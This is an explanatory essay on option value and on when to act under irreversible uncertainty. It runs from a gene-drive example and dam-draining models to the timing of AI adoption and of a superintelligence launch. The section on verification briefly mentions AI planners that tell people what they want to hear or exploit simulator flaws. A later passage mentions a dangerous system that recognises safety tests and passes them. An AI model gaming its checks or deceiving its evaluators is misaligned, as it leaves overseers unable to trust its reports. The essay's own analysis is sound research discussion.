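Economists have disagreed about whether both the quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck value are needed. Fisher argued in 1997 that they were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that in general they are not. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* argues that the quasi-option value has little practical use, because after the necessary correction it leads to the same decision as the Dixit-Pindyck value. The quasi-option value also doesn't change when the immediate benefit of acting goes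 up. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value is the simpler guide to a decision, but thinks the quasi-option value reveals more about the trade-off. For instance, a ministry that had already decided to wait could use it to work out how much it would be worth paying for the verifier.

The names don't reliably show which measure an author means. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value in words as the value of information gained by delay, but its formula subtracts the value of the best now-or-never choice, as the Dixit-Pindyck measure does. Some economists also use "option value" for a different concept that depends on people's dislike of risk.

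There is little evidence about how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. By contrast, Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa and found that the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75 percent of what people would pay on average.

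### The bad news principle

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (working paper 1980, journal article 1983), Bernanke used the same reasoning to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. He proposed that a firm should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that new information will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake.

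In the mosquito example, the plan has a 24 percent chance of failing the test. Releasing a plan that would fail has an average value of about −167, so waiting for the test avoids an average loss of 40. Waiting also loses a tenth of the 60 that the ministry would otherwise get by releasing only plans that pass, which is 6. Subtracting 6 from 40 gives 34, the same as the Dixit-Pindyck value.

The rule counts only the mistakes that waiting could prevent. The size of the possible upside doesn't matter, provided the cost of delay stays the same. Economists call this the *bad news principle*. Maoz (2004) explains in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”* that a firm that waits will still invest if the news is good. It therefore collects the profits that follow good news whether it invests now or later, so they cancel out when the two options are compared.

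In the widget factory example, if the higher of next year's two possible prices were 400 instead of 300, building now would be worth 1,100 and waiting about 1,273. Both values would be 500 higher than before, so the gain from waiting would still be 173. If the higher price stayed at 300 but the lower one were 50 instead of 100, building now would be worth only 350. Waiting would still be worth 773, because the firm would never build at the lower price, so the gain from waiting would rise to 423.

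The size of a plan's promised benefit can affect whether to wait, because a larger benefit often means that more is lost by delay. With the perfect verifier, waiting saves the ministry an average of 60 by preventing a bad release, but the ministry loses a tenth of the average benefit. If a good release is worth 100, that loss is 8 and the ministry should wait. If a good release is worth more than 750, the loss is more than 60 and the ministry should act now. A very large benefit can therefore be a good reason to hurry when people lose part of it for every year they wait, but it is a much weaker reason when they would still receive nearly all of it a year later.

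Bernanke also showed that a wider spread of possible bad news makes waiting more attractive, even to an investor who enjoys risk. But he pointed out that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if nothing is likely to reduce it soon. If the ministry won't learn more about the mosquitoes by next year, its doubts should be counted in the 80 percent and give it no further reason to wait.

How much people can learn also depends on how much they already know. Bernanke imagines an investor whose confidence is the share of white marbles in an urn, and who adds a white marble for each good result and a black one for each bad result. If the ministry judged the planner this way and its 80 percent confidence came from four white marbles out of five, one bad result would lower it to 67 percent, below the now-or-never threshold. If it came from 80 white marbles out of 100, one bad result would lower it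 only to 79 percent and the decision would stay the same. So when two approvers have the same confidence, the one with less evidence usually has more to gain from waiting for the next result.

### What has to be true for waiting to pay

These results depend on the plan being irreversible. If the ministry could recall the mosquitoes after a failed test, at no cost and before they did any harm, releasing them now would be worth 60 and waiting only 54. The ministry would then do better to release them at once and recall them if the test failed.

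The plan also has to remain available during the wait, and the information has to arrive without anyone carrying the plan out. Fisher and Hanemann call the second condition a very important assumption. It was reasonable in their example, since researchers found the wild maize by searching for it, and developing the land would have destroyed the plant. It may not be reasonable for a gene drive if some of the drive's effects appear only after release.

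The verifier might also not be ready on time. Suppose the ministry will decide after a year with or without it. At 80 percent confidence, waiting is better than releasing now if the verifier has more than about a 6 percent chance of being ready. At 90 percent confidence, it needs more than about a 44 percent chance. The 6 percent threshold understates the harm of waiting, because if the verifier isn't ready after a year, the same calculation will favour waiting another year. A ministry that keeps waiting on such low odds could do so for decades while people die of malaria.

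*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, says that delay can be better than acting now only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action itself to improve. For example, the planner might use the year to design a gene drive that spreads less far. That possibility would be a reason to wait even without a verifier, but the ministry would have to estimate how likely it was.

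Finally, the approver has to be willing to act on what it learns. Suppose the ministry has already hired staff and promised a release date, and will go ahead even if the plan fails the test. Waiting is then worth 18, because the verifier's result doesn't change the decision and the mosquitoes are released a year late. If the ministry instead responds to every pass by asking for another test, it will never release the mosquitoes, and waiting is worth 0.

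## Does waiting bring the needed knowledge, or does only acting?

The ministry gained by waiting because biologists would finish their verifier whether or not anyone released a mosquito. This is *learning by waiting*, in which information comes with time or research. In *learning by doing*, people get information only by carrying out at least part of the plan. Biologists can watch a gene drive pass from parent to offspring in a cage, but they may not find out what happens to the animals that eat mosquitoes until the wild mosquitoes are gone.

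If the ministry could settle its doubts only through a release, waiting a year would have zero option value, just like waiting for a useless verifier. At 70 percent confidence, the ministry would refuse. It would learn nothing by refusing, so it would keep refusing even if the plan was good.

### An old dispute about wild land

Arrow and Fisher's case for postponing development assumed that a landowner learns by waiting. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, showed that their conclusions change if the owner can learn only by developing some of the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, agreed with him about learning by doing but argued that he had made a mistake about learning by waiting.

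Freeman claimed that quasi-option value could be negative even when information arrives by itself. Fisher and Hanemann said he had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preserving the land. That net benefit can be negative while the quasi-option value is positive, as in the ministry's case at 95 percent confidence.

Fisher and Hanemann agreed that learning by doing strengthens the case for some development if nothing else will produce the information, but they doubted that this happens often. An oil company unsure whether there is oil off the California coast has to drill exploratory wells. But someone unsure whether a forest contains medicinal plants can send botanists, and clearing the forest would not provide that information. Fisher and Hanemann thought most disputes over wild land resembled the forest case. In the version published in 1987, they called the finding that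 quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust".

The argument about medicinal plants applies only partly to new technology. The plants are already in the forest for botanists to find, but a gene drive has no effects on a wild ecosystem until somebody releases it. Until then, researchers can study the ecosystem and the drive separately, but they have to predict how the two will interact.

How much people have to do before they learn also matters. Freeman assumed that any development reveals everything, in which case the owner could clear a tiny plot and keep the rest of the forest. Fisher and Hanemann said that if each extra plot reveals a little more, the best amount to clear may lie between a tiny plot and the whole forest. A self-spreading gene drive has no equivalent of the tiny plot, so the ministry would get the information too late to use it.

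### If time reveals the danger

Economists have recently asked the same question to work out how fast society should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn by waiting. In their model, a new technology makes output grow faster but may lead to a disaster, such as a wave of disinformation that damages democracy. If a disaster is coming, it strikes at a random date, and some industries already using the technology cannot go back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

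The best policy in this model is to adopt gradually, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least harm, and to speed up as confidence grows. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. Half the industries using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times their output. In the model, the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent.

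If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption in this model because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

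All this assumes that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread, and they leave learning from early adoption to future work. The assumption could suit an approver who can watch other people use the same technology, but not one considering a plan that nobody has tried, because ten years without an accident while a gene drive stays in the laboratory are no evidence that it would be safe in the wild.

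### If use reveals the danger

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), Gans assumes instead that people learn about the technology's harms by using it.

His model has two periods, and people can partially adopt the technology. Suppose a ministry is considering a new insecticide. In each period, spraying the whole country is worth 100 if the insecticide is safe and −300 if it is harmful, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If the insecticide is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share of the country sprayed in the first. Without learning, the ministry would need to be 75 percent confident that the insecticide is safe before spraying.

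If the ministry can stop spraying when it finds harm, it needs to be only about 61 percent confident that the insecticide is safe. At 70 percent confidence, spraying everywhere loses 20 on average in the first period. But there is a 70 percent chance that the insecticide proves safe and earns another 100 later, which adds 63 on average after discounting for the delay. The expected total is a gain of 43, so a ministry that would otherwise refuse should spray the whole country to find out whether the insecticide is safe.

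Now suppose the insecticide stays in the soil, so every district the ministry sprays is committed for both periods. At 80 percent confidence, the ministry would spray everywhere if it could learn nothing. With learning by doing, its best choice is to spray about 69 percent of the country first, then the rest if no harm appears. That is worth 43, compared with 38 for spraying everywhere at once. At 73 percent confidence, it would refuse if it could learn nothing, but with learning by doing, spraying about 45 percent of the country is worth about 7. Below about 71 percent confidence, it should still refuse.

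These figures come from the payoffs in Gans's model. The cut-offs in his 2024 manuscript favour adoption more than those payoffs justify, but the direction of each result is the same.

Gans also compares learning by doing with what he calls lab learning, where research reveals harm without any adoption. The table shows how each affects first-period adoption compared with no learning. Here, an optimist would adopt if no learning were possible, and a pessimist would not.

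| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| By research alone | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists do not change |

If a plan is irreversible, then, an optimist has a reason to hold back whether learning comes from waiting or from acting. But a pessimist has a reason to start only if starting teaches them something.

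Gans thinks research works best when the thing under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to it. A laboratory test might show that AI makes schoolwork harder to assess but miss the personal tuition it would later give pupils, so regulators would delay something useful. A social media algorithm could also pass a test if its harm appears only after millions of people have adjusted to it.

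However, his argument for early adoption holds only if the harm appears before the next decision. If an insecticide's harm took 20 years to appear, spraying the whole country would not reveal it in time, and the ministry would be in the same position as if it could not learn at all.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a rule that allows for either waiting or only acting to bring the needed knowledge. A regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it in a restricted setting. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release it publicly or withdraw it.

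### A speed limit when both time and use teach

People often learn both by waiting and by acting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose level, meaning how far a company has developed or deployed it, can rise but never fall. People learn more as the level rises and as time passes. Some side effects may appear only after many people have used a technology for many years. Neither a long study of a few users nor a sudden rollout to everyone would reveal those effects quickly.

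The company chooses the level, and a regulator acting for society can tax it or set limits. The company wants to expand more than society does, because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't tell what else the company has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best *worst-case guarantee*, the one that does best for society when the company's private information and preferences are the least favourable possible.

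The regulator should work out how fast it would expand the technology itself, using only its own information, and make that the company's upper limit. It should charge the company nothing for staying below the limit and revise the limit as it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an *adaptive speed limit*.

The proof first shows that no rule can guarantee more. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case the regulator can't do better than the path it would have chosen itself.

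The rest of the proof shows that the speed limit never does worse than the regulator's path. If the company expands as fast as the limit allows, it follows that path exactly. If it goes slower, it must have learned something discouraging or want to keep the option of stopping. Suppose a good technology is worth 200 to the company and 100 to society, and each loses 300 from a bad one. The company wants to expand when it is more than 60 percent confident that the technology is good, while society would want it to be more than 75 percent confident. So if the company's private information makes it hold back, society would want that too. The limit is useful when the company is, for example, 65 percent confident, because it then wants to expand when society would not.

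When there are several periods, the company may also hold back because it expects to learn more. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society gains at least as much from this caution as the company does, after adjusting for the different scales on which the two value outcomes. They prove this for the final period, then work backwards.

In this argument, moving slowly is valuable because expansion is irreversible. A company that stays at a low level can remain there if bad news arrives next year, but one that has already expanded cannot go back. If it could go back freely, it could expand now, learn from doing so and shrink again if necessary.

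An earlier paper by the same economists, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), covers only learning by doing and explains why a fixed quota can be better than a tax. Suppose a company expands step by step while watching for a rare catastrophe. Each step without a catastrophe makes it slightly more confident, so it never finds a reason to stop and continues long after society would have stopped. Under a simple tax on each unit of research, the possible losses from this have no upper bound, whereas a fixed quota stops the company whatever it believes.

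The speed limit helps only if the regulator can measure the level of the technology and adjust it by degrees. With a self-spreading gene drive, the level jumps from zero to its maximum in one step, so the ministry can only decide whether to allow the release, based on what it can learn beforehand.

### What could a verifier check?

How much the ministry can learn before acting depends on the methods it has for checking the plan. The main candidates are formal proof, criticism by other AI systems, interpretability and simulation. These methods check different things, so a plan can pass one check without resolving the approver's main concern.

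Formal proof is the strictest kind of check. A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step of an argument follows from the assumptions and earlier steps, regardless of who wrote the argument or whether anyone can follow all of it. This works extremely well in mathematics because the claims are exact. If the checker is sound and the theorem states what people meant, a proof that passes settles the question.

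A planner could prove that its release schedule stays within the budget, or that the mosquito population collapses in a particular set of equations, but not that wild mosquitoes follow those equations. Suppose the ministry's 20 percent chance of a bad plan consists of 5 percentage points for errors in reasoning, which a proof would expose, and 15 for false assumptions about nature. A successful proof would raise the ministry's confidence in the plan from 80 to only about 84 percent. Waiting a year for the proof would still be worth 31.5, compared with 20 for releasing now, because it would prevent some bad releases without blocking any good ones.

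Other AI systems can challenge a plan's assumptions. In the kind of debate Christiano described, one AI could claim that bats will find other food, and another could point to a valley where they didn't. A human judge then needs to settle only that point. But that requires evidence, and neither system can produce observations of a release that has never happened.

The critics may also share the planner's mistakes. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. Suppose two critics each pass 90 percent of good plans and 20 percent of bad ones. If their errors are independent, two passes raise the ministry's confidence in the plan from 80 to almost 99 percent. If they always make the same errors, the second pass adds no information, and the ministry's confidence should stay at about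 95 percent. A ministry that mistook identical critics for independent ones would underestimate the chance of a bad plan by a factor of more than four.

**Interpretability** research tries to understand what an AI system is doing by studying its internal workings. It could help with the problem of the diamond in the vault by showing whether the planner reports what it has worked out or what people would like to hear. But checking the planner's honesty can't rule out honest mistakes in the plan, such as an error about bats. On the ministry's earlier figures, a trustworthy planner still produces a bad plan 5 percent of the time, so proving that the planner is honest could raise confidence in the plan to 95 percent at most.

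**Simulation** is a direct way to predict a plan's effects, and the ministry could simulate the release thousands of times. But the results are only as good as the model. If it leaves out the bats, every run will miss the effects on them. Testing the model requires data from similar events, and for a new kind of intervention, the first such data may come from the first release. A planner that searches for plans that do well in simulation may also find ones that succeed only because of a flaw in the simulator, just as models in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* learned to pad their explanations.

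Each of the four methods can make up for some of the others' gaps. A proof can rule out mistakes in a simulator's code, critics can look for missing species, and interpretability might reveal that the planner knew about a species and left it out. None of them can replace observation when the doubt is about how the world will respond to something new.

### Will planners outrun the checks?

Verifiers are likely to improve while the ministry waits, but planners will improve too. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because checking takes human time and experience, and sometimes people have to wait to see how things turn out.

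This creates what Catalini and his co-authors call a *measurability gap* between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check. People first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they could check in seconds. As AI takes on longer tasks with higher stakes, more of its work falls into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone", where work is cheap to produce but too expensive to verify.

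A difference in growth rates can open a large gap within a few years. If the number of AI plans doubled every year and the capacity to check them grew by 20 percent a year, people who could check every plan today could check about 8 percent of them after five years.

The supply of human checkers may even shrink. People learn to judge difficult work by doing easier work first, and AI is taking over some of that easier work. Catalini and his co-authors call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Senior experts also help create the data that trains their replacements. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports Catalini's view that competition pushes companies to use AI output before anyone has fully checked it.

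These predictions come from an economic theory and depend on checking remaining limited by human time. According to the same paper, investment in monitoring tools and training could let verification grow alongside AI. In mathematics, proof-checking software can already verify a long proof without taking up an expert's time.

Newer planners may also be harder to check individually. If planners' reasoning became more difficult to follow as they improved, waiting for a better one would make the task harder for an approver who hoped to judge a planner by its reasoning.

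### Keeping the same plan

The ministry has to check only one plan, not every plan or the newest planner. It can store that plan unchanged while the tools for checking it improve, and the planner can't revise it to get past a verifier that didn't exist when the plan was written. In three years, critics may be well ahead of a planner that is far ahead of them today.

Suppose a verifier always passes 90 percent of good plans. Next year it will pass 60 percent of bad plans like the stored one, but in three years only 20 percent. If each year's delay still reduces the value by a tenth, waiting one year is worth about 32 and waiting three years about 44. If the ministry instead replaces its plan every year with one from the latest planner, the new plan may be no better on average but just as hard for that year's verifier to check. The verifier would then still pass 60 percent of bad plans after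 three years, so waiting that long would be worth only 26.

An approver who keeps switching to the newest plan may never have one old enough to check. Newer plans will often look better, so switching is tempting. The approver can accept a newer plan when its extra benefit outweighs having to start the checks again.

A stored plan can also go out of date. Mosquitoes evolve, people move and the climate changes, so release sites that suited one year may be wrong five years later. If the planner updates the plan, some of the old checks no longer apply. The ministry can limit this by recording the data and assumptions behind the plan, so that later checkers know what to retest. It should also avoid relying on a new verifier built from the same model as the planner, because the two may miss the same errors even after a long delay.

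Waiting for better tools helps only with questions that research can answer. Suppose research will eventually expose the faults in half of all bad gene-drive plans, but only a release would reveal the faults in the other half. If the plan passes every check, the ministry's confidence in it will rise from 80 percent to about 89 percent and then stop rising. The ministry will learn nothing more by waiting, so the now-or-never threshold of 75 percent applies and it should release the mosquitoes. If its confidence had started at 50 percent, the same checks would have raised it to only 67 percent. More waiting would not bring it up to the threshold, so the ministry would have to refuse the plan unless it found a smaller or safer way to learn by doing.

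## How long is it worth waiting when delay costs lives?

People keep dying of malaria while the ministry waits. These deaths are a *background hazard*, meaning harm from causes other than the plan that occurs at some yearly rate until the approver acts. The earlier calculations accounted for it by taking 10 percent off the plan's value for a year's delay. That was enough to compare acting now with waiting for a verifier due next year. But if the ministry's researchers instead make the plan a little safer every month, the ministry has to decide when it is safe enough.

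### When to stop waiting

Suppose a town lies below a cracked dam. Engineers could end the danger for good by draining the reservoir, but draining it might itself burst the dam. The chance of that, r, is 20 percent today and falls at a rate s of 30 percent a year as the engineers improve their method. Meanwhile the dam may burst by itself, with a background hazard m of 1 percent a year. If the engineers drain the reservoir after t years, the town's chance of survival is:

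e^(−m × t) × (1 − r)

The first part is the chance that the dam lasts until then, and the second is the chance that the draining works.

By waiting a little longer, the engineers make the draining safer at a rate of s × r. They also risk the dam bursting first, which makes a difference only if the draining would have worked, so waiting costs them m × (1 − r). They should act when the gain has fallen to the level of the cost:

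r = m / (m + s)

With these figures, they should drain the reservoir when the risk reaches about 3.2 percent, after about 6.1 years. The town's chance of survival is then 91 percent, compared with 80 percent if they had acted at once. If the background hazard were 5 percent, they should act when the risk reaches about 14 percent, after about 1.1 years, and waiting would improve the town's chances only from 80 to 81 percent. With a hazard of 7.5 percent or more, they should not wait at all. (These are continuous rates, so a rate of 30 percent removes about 26 percent of the risk in a year.)

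Binder proposed this model in 2021 for deciding when to deploy a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) cites it as earlier work on the same problem. Binder assumed that people can deploy the system whenever they like, that it will either secure humanity's future or cause extinction, and that only the chance of the good outcome matters. For the formula above, he also assumed a constant background hazard and a risk that falls at a steady rate.

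If the engineers stopped making progress, s would be zero, and by this rule they should drain the reservoir at once, even if draining it were 99 percent likely to burst the dam. This is correct for the town, because a constant hazard will eventually destroy it, and a 1 percent chance of lasting survival is better than none.

For the mosquito release it would be wrong, because a bad release leaves people worse off than no release. If G is the gain from a good plan and L the loss from a bad one, the rule becomes:

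r = m / (m + s) × G / (G + L)

The ministry's gain is 100 and its loss is 300, so the second fraction is a quarter. If research has stopped, the first fraction is 1 and the ministry can accept a 25 percent risk, the same as the now-or-never threshold of 75 percent confidence. If the risk falls at 30 percent a year and delay reduces the plan's value by 10 percent a year, the ministry should wait until the risk is about 6 percent, which takes about 3.9 years from a starting risk of 20 percent. Waiting that long makes the plan worth about 51 in today's terms, compared with 20 for releasing the mosquitoes now.

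The ministry can decide each year whether to wait one more, without forecasting the whole course of the research. When the risk is 20 percent, another year would reduce it by about 5 percentage points. That reduction is worth about 21 to the ministry, compared with a loss of about 4 from the delay.

Assuming that risk falls over time makes sense when people are improving the plan. If they are checking it without changing it, the ministry should use the earlier calculation for the verifier, which includes the value of what the check might reveal.

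### Whose losses count?

The harm from a year's delay depends on whose losses the approver counts. The table applies Binder's rule to a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls at 30 percent a year.

| Share of the benefit lost per year of delay | Act when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth | About 3 in a billion | 60 years |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13.7 years |
| 1% | 3.2% | 6.1 years |
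| 2.5% | 7.7% | 3.2 years |
| 5% | 14.3% | 1.1 years |
| 7.5% | 20% | None |

The top row is close to an argument that Bostrom made in 2003. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay uses up only a tiny share of the time available, whereas extinction would lose all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years uses up 1 percent of it.

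Bostrom concluded that a standard utilitarian, who gives equal weight to every life that might ever exist, should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. His comparison leaves out anything else that might destroy humanity during the delay. Even a 0.1 percent yearly chance of such destruction would shorten the best wait in the table from 60 years to less than 14.

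Binder used the same 0.1 percent for humanity as a whole, with a deployment risk that falls by 10 percent a year. On those figures, people should deploy the system when the risk reaches about 1 percent. A government that feared for its own survival might face a hazard of 1 percent a year, which would justify a risk of about 9 percent. Binder pointed out that publishing a safety technique could therefore be harmful if it made the system safe enough for such a government to deploy but not safe enough for everyone else. The harm depends on whether the government would otherwise have held back. If it would have deployed the system a few years later at 9 percent anyway, the technique leaves people safer.

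People alive today face a much higher hazard than humanity does, because they are all going to die. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance speed against safety, and he worked out how in a 2026 paper.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares AI development to a risky bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics often use. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. Surgery carries a much larger risk on one day, but if it succeeds the patient gains many years of healthier life. The patient may also do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, as long as the disease doesn't kill them first.

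In this comparison, the disease stands for ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence whose goals matched ours could cure nearly everything that kills them, including ageing.

He begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, people would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do today, at about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

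(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be about 33 percent.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so he then lets the launch date vary. The average person's background risk of death is 2.5 percent a year. His formula for the best date, unlike Binder's, also counts the years people live before the launch. This makes little difference because 1,400 years is far longer than any sensible delay. With a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls at 30 percent a year, his formula gives a wait of 3.3 years and Binder's gives 3.2.

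### Very fast and very slow progress both favour acting early

The online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes detailed tables of the best waiting times. The following figures are for a case where launching today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and where people discount future years of life by 1.5 percent a year.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait |
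|---|---|
| 0.1% or less | None |
| 1% | 3.0 years |
| 10% | 10.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | About 1 year |

It is worth waiting longest when researchers reduce the risk at a moderate pace, because each year brings a useful improvement and the work takes many years. People gain almost nothing by waiting if researchers make almost no progress. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and further delay adds little.

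When the starting risk is higher, slow progress can instead favor a very long wait. With an 80 percent risk that falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is about 300 years, which for people alive today amounts to never launching. If there is no progress at all, then in the model it is best never to launch.

Discounting usually lengthens the best wait. Most of the benefit of a 1,400-year life is far in the future, so people who discount the future gain less from a launch but still risk losing the next few decades. With the same 50 percent risk and progress of 1 percent a year, the best wait is 3 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent, 29 years at 3 percent and 56 years at 5 percent. The effect can reverse if life after the launch is also much better, because impatient people then want the better life to start soon. With progress of 10 percent a year and life twice as good afterwards, raising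 the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

Risk aversion also lengthens the wait worth accepting. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He models this by making each extra year of life worth somewhat less than the one before, by an amount taken from health economics studies. In the simple choice between now and never, his middle estimate of risk aversion lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 percent to about 93 percent.

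A larger benefit can justify only so much risk. If life after the launch were so good that nothing before it mattered by comparison, people would care only about reaching it, and Binder's rule would apply again, with the discount rate added to the background hazard. At a 3 percent discount rate and progress of 10 percent a year, anyone facing a risk above about 34 percent should still wait, however good the result might be. The ministry's version of the rule has the same limit, because as G grows, the second fraction approaches 1 but the first doesn't change.

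### A short pause with the finished system

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Until a superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once one is ready to launch, they can examine it directly, test it under restrictions and perhaps use it to help with the work. Bostrom expects rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns as researchers run out of easier problems.

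Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, halves in the first six months and then falls by 5 percent a year. Waiting six months removes 10 percentage points of risk, while about 1.2 percent of people die of other causes. Waiting another year would remove only half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people would die. It is therefore best to launch after six months, when the risk is 10 percent.

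In most scenarios Bostrom examines, the best pause at this stage lasts between a few months and a few years. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In some scenarios, it is even worth hurrying to build the system to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

The background risk of death may change too. The pause should be shorter if almost-finished AI systems made wars or engineered diseases more likely, and it could be much longer if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people learning that death rates from ageing will fall by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with about the same risk of dying as in a wait of less than 10 years at today's death rates.

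### A policy instead of a date

All these calculations assume that people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom drops that assumption in a final model, where the chance of catastrophe when the system is ready could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the developers consider all seven equally likely. Safety work lowers the risk from its starting level, and the developers run a test each time the risk falls by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment.

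The developers' estimate starts at 50 percent, the average of the seven. Ignoring improvements between tests, one pass would lower it to about 20 percent and one fail would raise it to about 80 percent. A second pass would lower it to about 12 percent. Tests like these soon expose the most dangerous systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

The developers do best if they launch early when the system repeatedly passes its tests and keep working on it when it repeatedly fails. A launch date fixed in advance would be too late if the system is safe and too early if it is dangerous. They need a policy that states what they will do after each possible test result. Bostrom compared the best policy with the best fixed pause and found that testing always improved the expected outcome, in some scenarios by allowing an earlier launch and in others by making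 the launch safer. The improvements were small, partly because his tests were infrequent and crude.

The model assumes that a test result depends only on how dangerous the system is, so it doesn't account for a dangerous system that recognises the tests and passes them.

Decision-makers also have to follow the policy when the time comes. Bostrom describes a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Decision-makers could similarly postpone a launch each time the date arrives. The people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with decades still to live and good reason to leave the risk to their successors.

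### The old and sick have less time to wait

Even people who count only those now alive may disagree about the best date. If the risk is 20 percent and falls at 30 percent a year, as in the dam engineers' figures, then by Binder's rule someone with about 10 years left to live should want to act at once, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four and a half years.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of social policy do, favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain. The old and ill may also die before a launch becomes safer.

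He considers an opposing view that someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. This view would favour the young and a longer wait. He rejects it because people may want fewer years in old age only when those years bring illness and loneliness, which he expects superintelligence to relieve. Even now, many very old people value their time highly. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

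### What the critics say is missing

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. He points out that many of those people, himself included, care about future generations. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. He suggests that concern for children, which favours waiting, roughly cancels out concern for elderly parents, which favours speed.

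A little concern for future generations can make a much longer wait worthwhile. One critic on the forum considered a launch with a 50 percent risk of extinction that falls by 5 percent a year. Someone interested only in their own life expectancy should wait about 9 years, when the risk would be 32 percent. The critic suggested that people might give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, which would let them wait about 22 years and reduce the risk to about 16 percent.

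Bostrom replied to his forum critics that the narrow view may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He said he was not defending the narrow view as correct. He also argued that governments, judged by their spending, come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if none ever exist.

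Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want for themselves. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. In the simple choice between now and never, someone who would accept at most a 10 percent risk must regard 1,400 years of life as only about 11 percent better than 40. But that person may also be thinking of their children, their country or a world they can understand, none of which appears in the calculation. Bostrom accepted that people have such preferences. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis, which he had not done, and that AI might help people understand the world better.

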